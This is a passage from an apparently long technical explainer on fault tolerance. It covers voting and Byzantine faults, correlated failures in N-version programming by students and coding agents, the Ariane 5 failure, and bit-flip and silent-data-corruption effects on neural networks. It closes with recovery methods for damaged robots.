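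These numbers apply to unsigned messages, whose contents the sender fully controls. If each unit adds a signature that no other unit can forge, a faulty computer can no longer misreport what the detector sent, and the other units can tell that a detector is faulty if it signs two different readings. Lamport and colleagues show that signed messages make the problem solvable for any number of faults. Their proofs also assume that every message arrives and that the receiver knows who sent it and can detect when a message is missing.

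Byzantine faults can occur without malice, for example when a message arrives at the very edge of its time slot and counts as valid for one receiver but late for another. NASA's *Test Stories* describes an experiment in which researchers bombarded a communication chip with heavy ions. Byzantine faults caused several system failures in many thousands of runs, mainly because of marginal timing. Driscoll, Hall and colleagues reported in 2003 that a series of Byzantine incidents in the controls of one type of airliner almost led to its grounding, according to a synopsis by the Bielefeld research group RVS.

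### Failures with a shared cause

The formulas for voting multiply the failure probabilities of separate units, which is valid only if the units fail independently. The bound of 3f + 1 doesn't require independence, but it covers only f faults, and one cause may produce more than that at once. The hospital robot's four low-mounted motors in the flooded corridor were an example.

A simple model divides each unit's failures into a shared part, which disables all the units together, and an independent part. Suppose a unit fails with probability 0.01 and a tenth of its failures are shared. All three units then fail together with probability 0.001. Otherwise, each unit fails on its own with probability 0.009, and at least two of the three do so with probability 3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³, or about 0.00024. The total probability that at least two units fail is about 0.0012, roughly four times the 0.0003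 it would be if all failures were independent.

| Arrangement | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Three out of five | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |

Going from three units to five reduces independent failures thirtyfold but hardly changes the values in the right-hand column. Adding more copies cannot bring those values below 0.001, just as taking more readings could not remove the error shared by the robot's range readings. If a tenth of failures are shared, voting makes the system at most ten times as reliable as one unit.

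The nuclear industry has led the study of such failures, with a first guideline in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Analysts at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, look for groups of components likely to fail for the same reason, usually because they have the same job, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A designer can counter these shared causes by buying from two manufacturers, having different technicians service the spares, or mounting two of the motors higher up, but somebody must think of the cause first. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

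### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Software is the extreme case of redundant parts failing together, because a copy of a program contains every mistake in the original. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* contrasts design faults with physical wear, for which engineers generally accept that copies fail independently. N-version programming tries to achieve the same independence in software. Several teams write programs to one specification without consulting each other, and the machine takes a vote among the programs' outputs.

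Knight and Leveson tested the assumption by having 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

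Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), about 127 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. Chance can't explain a tenfold difference.

The students had not copied from one another, and programs from both universities failed on the same inputs. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everybody. They did not blame the specification, which had been debugged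 in an earlier experiment.

Voting would still have reduced failures about nineteenfold. We can calculate this from the published counts by considering every possible trio of the 27 programs and assuming that a trio fails whenever at least two of its members do. A single program failed 702 times per million cases on average, and a trio would have failed about 37 times. If the programs had failed independently, a trio would have failed only about once, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated its failures by a factor of more than 30. For a system on which lives depend, that underestimate matters more than the improvement.

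Most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the result might not extend to other applications. They also noted that their most experienced real-time programmer made several of the common mistakes.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Agents from five systems, running 23 different models, wrote the launch program in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million cases that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Using different languages gave little protection, since more than half of the cross-language pairs in which both programs had failures failed on exactly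 the same inputs. Many programs had computed the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them.

Voting reduced the mean number of failures for the agents' programs from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios. Much of this threefold gain came from one bad program, which caused more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program mean would have been about 173. The students' programs included a similar outlier, but without it their mean would still have been 358, nearly ten times the 37 for their trios. The agents' programs were more reliable than the students', but voting helped them less because so many contained the same mistake. Both experiments used a single specification, so neither gives a figure that a designer could apply to a robot.

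A designer can't easily measure the right figure either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical systems need. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, a single test machine would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before it failed, and coincident failures are rarer still.

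### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems, units that measured its orientation and movement. Their hardware and software were identical. One was active, and the other ran alongside it so that the main computer could switch over at once if the first failed.

On Ariane 5's maiden flight, on 4 June 1996, both inertial reference units shut down about 37 seconds after ignition began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the shutdown to a routine kept from Ariane 4. The routine aligned the units before lift-off and had no purpose afterwards, but it was set to keep running for about the first 40 seconds of flight. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4,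 so the number became too large to convert.

The software treated this as a sign of broken hardware and stopped the processor, as its specification required. The backup unit shut down first. The active unit shut down for the same reason one cycle later, at most 72 milliseconds, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The computer read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position. The rocket veered, broke up and exploded.

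The unprotected conversion was a fault that had been dormant through every flight of Ariane 4. The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected because they believed that the values were physically limited or had a large margin. They did not protect all seven partly because they had a target of 80% for the processor's workload. Nobody had tested the units on the ground with simulated data from Ariane 5's own trajectory, a test that would have exposed the problem.

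A third identical unit would have shut down too. The Board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures, for which stopping one processor and switching to another is quite rational. As a result, the rocket switched off two healthy units that, the Board noted, could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

### Listed faults and a common answer

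Every result about redundancy starts from a list of faults. The voting formula requires the probability that a unit fails, von Neumann's threshold requires the error rate of a gate, and the bound of 3f + 1 requires the number of faulty units. The list for Ariane 5 included a broken processor but not a healthy one given a number too large for its software. The flooded corridor isn't on such a list either. Three healthy range sensors pointed at the walls would all report a clear way ahead, so voting among them would not detect the flood.

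Voting also needs a correct answer on which healthy units agree. This is simple for yes-or-no signals, but noisy range readings rarely match exactly, so a voter usually takes the middle one or accepts values that are close enough. Borderline values can still cause trouble. Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision, because correct programs in an earlier experiment had appeared to fail just by calculating in a different order. When Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, some programs still failed because they measured an angle from the other side, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding.

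Many decisions have no single correct answer. Suppose the hospital robot has three separately written planning programs, and a linen trolley stands in the middle of the corridor. Two programs keep to normal speed, one steering left and the other right. The third goes straight and brakes to a halt. All three plans are safe. But a voter that takes the middle value of each command, as it would for range readings, will combine the third program's straight course with the other two's normal speed, and the robot will hit the trolley.

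## Do neural networks keep working on faulty hardware?

A designer who protects a machine against faults by having three computers vote must buy two spare computers. Neural networks once seemed to offer fault tolerance without the spares. Pfeifer listed it among their advantages in 1996, and the usual explanation was that a network spreads what it has learned over so many connections that losing a few hardly matters. If that is right, the hospital robot could still deliver medicines when the chip running its steering network is damaged.

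The evidence of the time supported the claim. NETtalk, the pronunciation network in Pfeifer's example, had fewer than 19,000 weights, or connection strengths, and tolerated such damage. Simple arithmetic shows how spreading can produce this tolerance. Suppose a unit adds up signals from 1,000 connections, each of which contributes 0.001 to a total of 1. If each connection has a 1% chance of failing, the total will average 0.99 and will rarely differ from that by more than 0.01.

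If one connection contributes 0.5 and the other 999 share the rest, the average is still 0.99. But one time in a hundred the large connection fails, and the total falls to about half. Measuring only the average would make the two units seem equally tolerant.

### Super weights and single bits

Large language models resemble the second unit. McCourt and colleagues point to earlier findings that conventionally trained models depend on a handful of outsized "super weights", and that longer training increases the number of such weak points. A fault in one of them can turn the model's output into nonsense. Most vision-language-action models build on language models, so robots may have the same problem, although the experiments below did not test any.

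Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured the average effect of a single fault on language models with about 4 to 9 billion weights. In each trial they flipped one random bit, either in a stored weight or in an intermediate result. Averaged over three models, accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points on any of 13 tasks, and usually by much less. Errors in the early layers mostly faded as later layers rescaled the signals, but errors in the last three or four layers did more harm because little computation remained to dampen them.

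The effect of a flip, however, depends heavily on which bit it hits. These models stored each number in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten for the digits. Flipping the last digit bit changes a number by at most 0.1%. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.02 multiplies it by 65,536, giving about 1,311. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one model scored 84% without faults, 63% when the flip hit the top exponent bit, and at least 80% when it hit any other bit. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in sixteen, which lowers the average score by 21/16, or 1.3 points. This accounts for the entire average loss that Huang and colleagues measured for this model and task at the same stage of the calculation.

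A single bit flip can also ruin a model. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model whose weights they stored as 8-bit integers. They ran 500 trials, flipping each bit of the main weight matrices with a probability of 0.0003, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. In most trials, the model's perplexity, which measures how uncertain it is about the next word, stayed close to normal. But it rose above 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst. Liu and Chen then narrowed down the faults in some of the collapsed models and found individual flips that caused a collapse on their own.

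The traced bit flips all affected weights that multiply the same input signal. That signal reached a magnitude of about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed below 0.2. Because the output error is the weight error times the signal, the same flip caused about thirty times as much output error there as in weights that multiply the neighbouring signals.

If every collapse came from a single flip, a collapse rate of 5.2% implies about 180 critical bits among the 680 million in those matrices. A random flip would then ruin the model about once in 4 million tries. An engineer who tests a few hundred flips may therefore find the network very tolerant, even though a network in a fleet that runs for years could still fail completely.

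Liu and Chen also tested a remedy that mixes the strong signal with the others before the multiplication and adjusts the weights so that the result stays the same, apart from rounding. A magnitude of 6 spread evenly over all 768 signals would become about 0.22 in each. With this change, they saw no collapses from random flips in experiments of 1,000 trials. The old explanation that spreading protects a network was therefore correct, but it was a mistake to assume that training always produces this spreading.

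Results from small networks also depend on which weights fail. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, set 40% of the weights in a digit-recognising network to zero. Accuracy fell from 98% to 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 31 points over five runs. They had trained this network to withstand deliberately altered images, and that training made networks begin to fail at lower fault rates than ordinary ones.

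A hardware defect can also corrupt several bits at once. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the logic gates of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large networks. About half of the corrupted values were zero. Among the ordinary bit-flip errors, fewer than 40% involved a single bit, compared with 72% to 98% in an earlier report on ordinary processors. Exponent bits flipped less often than digit bits. Experiments that flip single bits uniformly at random therefore underestimate how many bits a GPU defect corrupts at once and overestimate how often it flips a dangerous exponent bit.

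### Training with the faults present

Ordinary training does nothing to discourage super weights, because no weights fail during training. McCourt and colleagues instead trained models on simulated faulty hardware, with the aim of saving energy. Chips avoid arithmetic errors by running at a high voltage, and the energy of each switching operation grows with the square of the voltage, so a chip that is allowed to make errors can run at a lower voltage and use much less energy.

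The simulated chip detects its errors but does not correct them. Nearly all the arithmetic in a large language model consists of long sums of products. Alongside each number, the chip carries the remainder after division by a small number, say 7. For 12 × 15, the remainders are 5 and 1, so the product should leave a remainder of 5 × 1 = 5, as 180 does. If a flipped bit turns 180 into 188, the remainder is 6 and the check fails. The chip runs this check after every four products. If the check fails, the chip discards those four products and continues from the previous subtotal, as if the four weights had been zero.

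In the simulation, each block of four failed independently with probability p, which the team varied from 0 to 0.2. Different blocks failed each time the model processed a text, so the model could not adapt to one damaged spot. The team trained thousands of models, in 16 sizes from 8 million to 930 million parameters (mostly weights).

Models trained without faults did badly on the faulty chip. Their predictions spread over too many possible next words and changed in ways that no rescaling could repair. At high fault rates, extra training data could make them worse, which would fit the growing number of super weights. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate in use exceeded the rate in training. The robot hand trained with stuck touch sensors similarly tolerated the disturbance included in its training.

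McCourt and colleagues measured the effect of faults by asking how large a fault-free model would have to be to perform as well as a model on the faulty chip. If a model with 100 million parameters on the faulty chip matches a fault-free one with 60 million, its useful share is 60%. They found that this share falls at first as models grow, then recovers.

The reason lies in how quickly each kind of model improves with size. Write n for the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by 40 million. The part of the prediction error that depends on size, L, follows

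without faults: ln L = constant − a × n

with faults: ln L = constant − b × n − c × n²

Here b is smaller than a, so at first the models with faults gain less from growing and fall behind. But the term with c makes each further increase in size more useful than the last. Setting the two errors equal gives the useful share:

ln (useful share) = −k − (1 − b/a) × n + (c/a) × n²

where k depends on the two constants. The share is lowest at n = (a − b)/(2c), where both kinds of model improve equally fast, and beyond that the models with faults catch up. With the invented values a = 0.30, b = 0.24, c = 0.01 and k = 0.2, it would be 82% at 40 million parameters, 61% at 800 million and 82% again at 16 billion.

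McCourt and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the models learn an efficient error-correcting code. A crude way to protect information is to repeat it, but a larger calculation has more places to go wrong and so needs more copies of each value. With repetition, the useful share of the model should therefore shrink towards zero as the model grows. In a "good" code, the redundancy stays a fixed fraction of the whole. The recovery is visible in the data regardless of which formula is fitted, once the effect of limited training data has been subtracted. The code is an inference, and nobody has yet found one inside a trained model.

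Robustness also requires more training data. With faults, a model's error falls more slowly as its training text grows, so it needs more text than a fault-free model to reach the same error, and the ratio between the two amounts rises with the amount of text. If the rate of improvement were 10% lower, for example, each tenfold increase in the faulty model's training text would raise this ratio by 26%.

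The conjecture is that, below some threshold fault rate, the useful share stays above a fixed fraction however large the model becomes. This would be a counterpart to von Neumann's threshold for unreliable gates. The fitted formula can't show whether the conjecture is true, because the formula can't hold at every size. With the invented values above, the useful share would pass 100% at about 39 billion parameters, which is implausible for a model that keeps losing some of its calculations.

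The outcome at that scale depends on whether faults raise the minimum prediction error. No model can predict text perfectly, so the error levels off at some minimum. If faults raise this minimum even slightly, a fault-free model of some finite size will match the best that any faulty model can ever do, and the useful share will fall to zero as the faulty model grows. If faults leave the minimum unchanged, the share can stay high. The errors of the largest models in the experiment were still too far above the minimum to reveal a difference. McCourt and colleagues estimate that a reasonable extension would take about 100 million GPU-hours, compared with the 40,000 they used.

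Even a positive answer would cover only the kind of fault they simulated, which strikes independently and which the chip always notices.

### Wrong results without an alarm

Chips in use today sometimes make undetected errors, which engineers call silent data corruption. A worn or badly made circuit returns a wrong number, and the program continues with it without reporting an error. Memory usually has codes that detect and correct flipped bits, but much of the arithmetic circuitry has no such protection.

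As Tung and colleagues note, Google, Meta and Alibaba have reported such errors in the ordinary processors of their data centres. Training a large model makes them more likely to occur because it uses thousands of GPUs for weeks. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from Meta, which attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training on 16,000 GPUs, and from Google, which estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. That is one incident every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, or one every 220 years on a single GPU. At that rate, the risk would be negligible for one hospital robot but not for a fleet of 10,000.

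A faulty chip is hard to detect because nearly all its results are correct. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and estimated an error rate of two in a billion. The correct value was about −8.6 × 10²⁰, but the wrong results could be close to zero, have the wrong sign or be infinite. The errors appeared only for inputs in certain ranges.

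Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Testing before deployment had caught only a quarter of them, and 40% first showed errors after about a year of use. Temperature, clock speed and memory-error counts looked normal. In one case, engineers ran the same training job ten times from the same saved state. The prediction error jumped at different points in six of the runs, and the engineers began to suspect the hardware only after some runs went smoothly. Teams often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug first.

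Stress tests miss many faulty chips. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues report that diagnostic suites find about 70%. The two teams may be referring to different tests.

The typical effect of these errors on a model again differs from the worst. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) describe effects ranging from harmless numerical noise to stalled or diverging training. Tyagi and colleagues trained small language models 7,664 times with a simulated permanent defect in one of 16 GPUs. Depending on the number format and model size, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free value, and the rest degraded or crashed. In one 16-bit format, with the defect active at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, against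 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5% of runs had a perplexity of 192 or more.

Some of the runs that seemed to recover were also damaged. Their weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free model, and they scored lower on two language tests even though their perplexity was nearly normal. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, a study on real defective hardware, found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training already is.

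### Catching the faulty chip

The standard safeguard in training checks for infinities and for "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer returns for an undefined result such as 0/0. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, these made up only 1% of corrupted values, so the check would miss most errors unless a later calculation turned them into an infinity or NaN.

Checksums catch more. Take the matrix product

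(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50)

in which semicolons separate the rows. The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. The chip can get the same totals more cheaply by first adding up the rows of the second matrix, which gives 11 and 15, and then multiplying: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If the two routes disagree, something went wrong.

In training, however, low-precision numbers cause rounding differences that can hide a real error. AEGIS, a system built by Lei and colleagues, therefore calculates its sums from the more precise intermediate values inside the GPU, before the final rounding. It repeats suspicious calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports a fault only if the results differ. Training programs already calculate some results twice to save memory, so AEGIS also compares short fingerprints of the two. These checks slowed training by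 0.86%. After AEGIS was deployed, other methods found only one further incident.

Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, is used after somebody has noticed an anomaly. It replays the suspect stretch of training on two groups of GPUs with identical data and a fixed order of operations, so healthy chips must produce results that match to the last bit. The first difference in the results identifies the faulty group. Training can resume within an hour without that group, while a finer comparison identifies the faulty chip. By the time of publication, SDCHunter had dealt with 40 incidents.

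In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to contain errors before they reach the model's weights. They first tested which errors do lasting damage, and found that the worst were in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model attends to. These errors barely changed the prediction error at first but left the largest deviation at the end, whereas more conspicuous errors elsewhere tended to fade. TrainSDC therefore performs the attention calculations twice and monitors the others for unusual changes in signal strength. It also multiplies the gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights) by 2¹⁵ while it calculates them, then divides them by 2¹⁵ afterwards. Small numbers have zeros in their high exponent bits, and flipping one of those zeros makes the number enormous. Scaling up the numbers turns more of those bits into ones, and flipping a one shrinks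 the number.

On two models, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, this protection kept training close to the fault-free result even when unprotected training diverged, and it added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. The signal-strength monitor alone missed most errors that affected only ten values, catching 17 of 48 in one model and 7 of 48 in the other.

Xia and colleagues also assumed that faults are transient and disappear when the chip repeats the calculation, but all the incidents Lei and colleagues found came from permanent defects. Those defects caused errors so irregularly that repeating the calculation would usually give a different answer and reveal the fault. Repetition would not detect a chip that always makes the same mistake.

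A robot could use some of these methods, such as computing checksums or, if it has time, repeating a calculation. But the data-centre methods also rely on other GPUs that do the same work and on a saved state to which training can return. A robot can't undo a collision with a door frame by restoring a saved state, so it would have to catch the wrong number that caused it before the command reached its wheels.

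## Robots with damaged, worn or altered bodies

When one of the hospital robot's wheel motors seizes, the computer and its program still work, but the program no longer matches the robot's body, so a command that used to drive the robot straight ahead now turns it in a circle. Wear causes the same kind of mismatch more gradually, and a technician can cause one in a minute by refitting a camera at a slightly different angle.

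Engineers have four main ways to deal with damage, wear or alterations to a robot's body. These methods differ in how much people must prepare in advance and how much the robot must find out after its body changes.

| Approach | Prepared before the damage | Done after the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose and switch | A list of faults, sensors to detect them and a plan for each | Identify the fault and run its plan |
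| Rebuild a self-model | A program that can simulate many possible bodies | Make test movements, find the body that explains them, work out a new way to move |
| Search | A large collection of behaviours with predicted scores | Try a few and keep one that works |
| Adapt while running | One policy trained on many bodies or faults | Carry on, with recent movements as an extra input |

Diagnosis works well when the faults are few and easy to detect. A hospital robot with four motors could monitor each motor's current, disengage one that seizes and continue on the other three. But a more complicated machine, such as a walking robot with 18 motors that can each lock, go limp or weaken, has 54 possible single faults and 1,377 possible pairs. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) adds that self-monitoring sensors are expensive, and that the approach often fails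 because the diagnosis is wrong or the robot has not been given a suitable plan.

### Rebuilding a model of the body

A robot doesn't need a list of faults if it can work out what its body is now like. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) introduced a four-legged, starfish-shaped robot with a self-model, a simulation of its own body. According to *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013), the process starts when the self-model's predictions differ from the robot's sensor measurements. The robot then alternates between making a test movement and looking for the models that best predict the results of all the movements so far. Once it has a good model, it learns a new gait in simulation and uses it to walk. In the experiment, the robot found a way to walk after losing a leg.

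The choice of test movement matters because each one takes time and may damage the robot. Bongard told Scientific American that earlier trial-and-error methods might have needed hundreds of thousands of movements, during which a planetary rover could damage itself further or fall off a cliff. The program therefore keeps several competing models and, according to The Future of Things' *Self Modeling Robot*, carries out the movement for which their predictions differ most.

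Suppose the hospital robot veers left whenever it drives forward. In one model the left motor is weak, and in another a worn gear slips only in the forward direction. Driving forward again would not show which model is right, because both predict the same curve. A short movement in reverse would, because the robot would still veer if the motor were weak but not if the gear were worn.

*Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a later self-model that used cameras. Given the robot's current pose and any point in space, the model predicts whether part of the robot occupies that point. It was accurate to about 1% of the workspace, or roughly a centimetre for an arm that works within a metre, and could be used to detect, locate and recover from damage. However, a model of shape does not capture faults that leave the robot looking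 the same, such as a motor losing half its strength.

A self-model is also limited to describing damage that its simulator can represent. If the simulator can shorten or remove legs but cannot model a slipping gear, the search will select whichever incorrect body fits the data best.

### Trying gaits until one works

Cully and colleagues skipped diagnosis and had their damaged robot search for a behaviour that still worked. A gait for the six-legged robot has 36 adjustable parameters, far too many to search by trial and error on a damaged machine, so they did most of the search in advance, in a simulation of the healthy robot.

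The algorithm has five parts:

1. **The map.** The designers choose a few features that distinguish behaviours, here the share of time each of the six legs spends on the ground. With five possible values per leg, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A search through millions of simulated gaits finds the fastest one it can for each combination, and in the end filled about 13,000 of them.
2. **The prediction.** Each gait in the map carries its simulated speed as a prediction, with low confidence because the real robot has never tried it.
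3. **The trial.** When the robot's performance drops, it picks a gait with a high predicted speed, with some preference for gaits whose speed is still uncertain. It walks with this gait for a few seconds and measures its speed.
4. **The update.** The measurement replaces the prediction for that gait and shifts the predictions for similar ones.
5. **The stopping rule.** The search ends when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait in the map.

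The update is what makes the search quick. After a single trial, and leaving aside measurement noise, the rule for every other gait is

new prediction = old prediction + similarity × (measured speed − predicted speed of the gait tried)

where similarity runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the map predicts 0.32 metres per second for gait A, 0.31 for gait B and 0.26 for gait C (these numbers are invented). The robot tries A and manages only 0.05, which is 0.27 less than predicted. If B has a similarity of 0.9 to A, its prediction falls to about 0.07. If C has a similarity of 0.1, because it hardly uses the broken leg, its prediction falls only to about 0.23. One bad trial has ruled out B as well, and the robot tries C next. If C reaches 0.22 and no other gait has a prediction above that, the search is over. If some gait D still had a prediction of 0.25, the threshold would be 0.225 and the robot would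 go on.

Cully and colleagues ran 240 experiments on the real robot, 40 in each of six conditions. They compared the results with those of a standard hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (metres per second) | Median after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
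| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Over the four kinds of unrepaired damage, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials. Ninety per cent of the searches took between 24 and 134 seconds. The hand-designed gait is a weak comparison because it can't adapt, but performance also degraded gracefully relative to the robot's undamaged speed. After losing two of its six legs, the robot still walked at just over half that speed. The map was essential, since a similar search run directly on the 36 parameters found no gait that worked.

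The method also worked on an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. Across 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints, the arm usually got within 5 cm of the bin's centre in under 30 seconds, and always in under two minutes.

These results depend on having a usable simulation of the healthy robot and on someone choosing the features and the measure of performance. The robot must survive the failed trials and be able to measure how well it is doing, which the six-legged robot did by estimating its speed from a depth camera. The map must also contain a way of moving that still works. A six-legged robot has many ways to walk, but a two-wheeled hospital robot with a seized motor has almost no alternatives to search.

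The stopping rule also has a weakness, because it is relative. If every trial goes badly, all the predictions fall, and eventually a very slow gait will exceed 90% of the best prediction and end the search without a useful result.

### Recovery without a reset

The update rule treats a gait's speed as depending only on the gait, but in the field it also depends on how the last trial ended. A robot that has just stumbled begins its next attempt tilted, moving or facing the wrong way, and nobody is there to reset it. A gait that works well for one second may also fail over ten seconds.

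Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, addressed both problems on a simulated six-legged robot. Before testing, the program runs candidate gaits for 12 seconds each on robots with various kinds of damage, and learns to predict how each gait holds up over time. After damage, the robot tries a gait for 0.75 seconds, or 1.5 if the gait works well, then walks for 0.75 seconds with the best gait found so far. It makes up to ten such trials without a reset.

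The biggest difference from ordinary trial and error is in how the program treats uncertainty. Kim's version of the older method ranks gaits by

predicted quality + 1.5 × uncertainty

so the robot tends to explore. The new method subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty instead (0.5 on the first trial and 0.35 later). That makes sense for a robot that must live with the result of every fall, and removing the penalty did reduce the quality of the final gait.

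Kim scored the final gait from 0 to 1 on speed, straightness, energy use and stability. Over 108 simulated tasks, the new method scored 0.106 higher than the older one, and the share of very poor final gaits was 27.8 percentage points lower. The comparison was somewhat uneven because only the new method receives the type of damage and the affected leg as inputs, so some of the gain may come from a diagnosis that a real robot would have to make for itself. Kim's version of the older method also had only 24 gaits to choose from, compared with the 13,000 in Cully and colleagues' map.

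Scores stayed low after a leg broke or came off, and in about 70% of those tasks the robot stopped after its first trial. Locked joints were a milder problem, since the robot could still walk fairly well with its old gait. In those tasks the search found a better final gait, but average quality over the whole recovery was 0.035 lower than with no search. The margin of error for this difference includes zero, but searching may still reduce overall performance when the damage is slight and the job is short.

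### Policies that adapt while running

The remaining approach applies domain randomisation to the robot's body. Engineers train one policy on so many bodies that it can't rely on the details of any of them, and they give it a memory of recent sensor readings and commands. If the policy has been commanding a wheel to turn and the robot has not moved, that record is part of its next input and can change its next output. The policy can therefore adapt without a separate recovery phase, and the network's weights stay fixed throughout.

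LocoFormer, which the robotics company Skild AI released in 2025, is a policy of this kind. It was trained in simulation on a large variety of automatically generated robots. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) reports that this single policy can control legged and wheeled robots that were not in its training data, without precise information about their joints and limbs, and can adapt when a robot's body changes during use. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (Ai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary evidence that training on more bodies helps in general.

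*The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), a company post by Skild AI, reports how a policy trained on 100,000 simulated bodies responded to damage and other changes. When engineers cut off a four-legged robot's lower legs, it stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds and then began to walk with large swings of the thigh. With a locked knee, it took 2 to 3 seconds to shift its weight and walk on three legs. A wheeled robot started walking when its wheels jammed and went back to rolling once they were free. A four-legged robot that started upright on its hind legs fell over twice and stayed up on the third try, when its input included the record of the earlier falls.

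The post doesn't give the number of attempts or a success rate for any of these demonstrations, so they don't measure reliability. Even five successes in five attempts would not prove much, since a robot that succeeds 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

Liu and colleagues are more cautious on their project page, where they write that the policy may adapt too slowly to a sudden disturbance on some difficult bodies, partly because each simulated robot kept the same body throughout a training episode. The policy learned to identify its body but had little training on bodies that changed during an episode.

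Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained a 68-kilogram four-legged robot to cope with failing motors. The robot is too heavy to catch itself with the quick, small steps that smaller robots use. In every simulated episode, one of its 12 motors weakened at a random moment. At first the motor kept a quarter of its strength, and the training program reduced this to zero as the robot learned to cope.

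During training, a second network evaluated the policy's actions. It received the true state of every motor, while the policy received only ordinary sensor readings. An extra penalty pushed the policy's internal summary towards that of the second network, so the policy learned to infer the fault from the robot's movement. Most of the benefit of sensor history came from adding one past reading to the current one, and the final version used three readings spanning 40 milliseconds.

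The policy also controlled the rhythm of the robot's steps. After a knee motor failed, the robot often switched to walking on three legs, but after a hip motor failed, it could still partly use the leg. Knee faults were generally the hardest. In simulation, the robot had an exact map of the ground and coped with faults on stairs and ramps. The real robot had no such map, and Gravina and colleagues tested it only on a flat floor.

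A failed leg motor is more dangerous for a four-legged robot when it has an arm on its back. To reach something low on its front right, the robot tilts its body that way, which puts weight on the front right leg. If that leg has just lost power, the robot falls. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds two modules to the robot's controller. One estimates which leg joint is faulty, usually within about 0.05 seconds, and the other changes any requested tilt that would put weight on the faulty leg.

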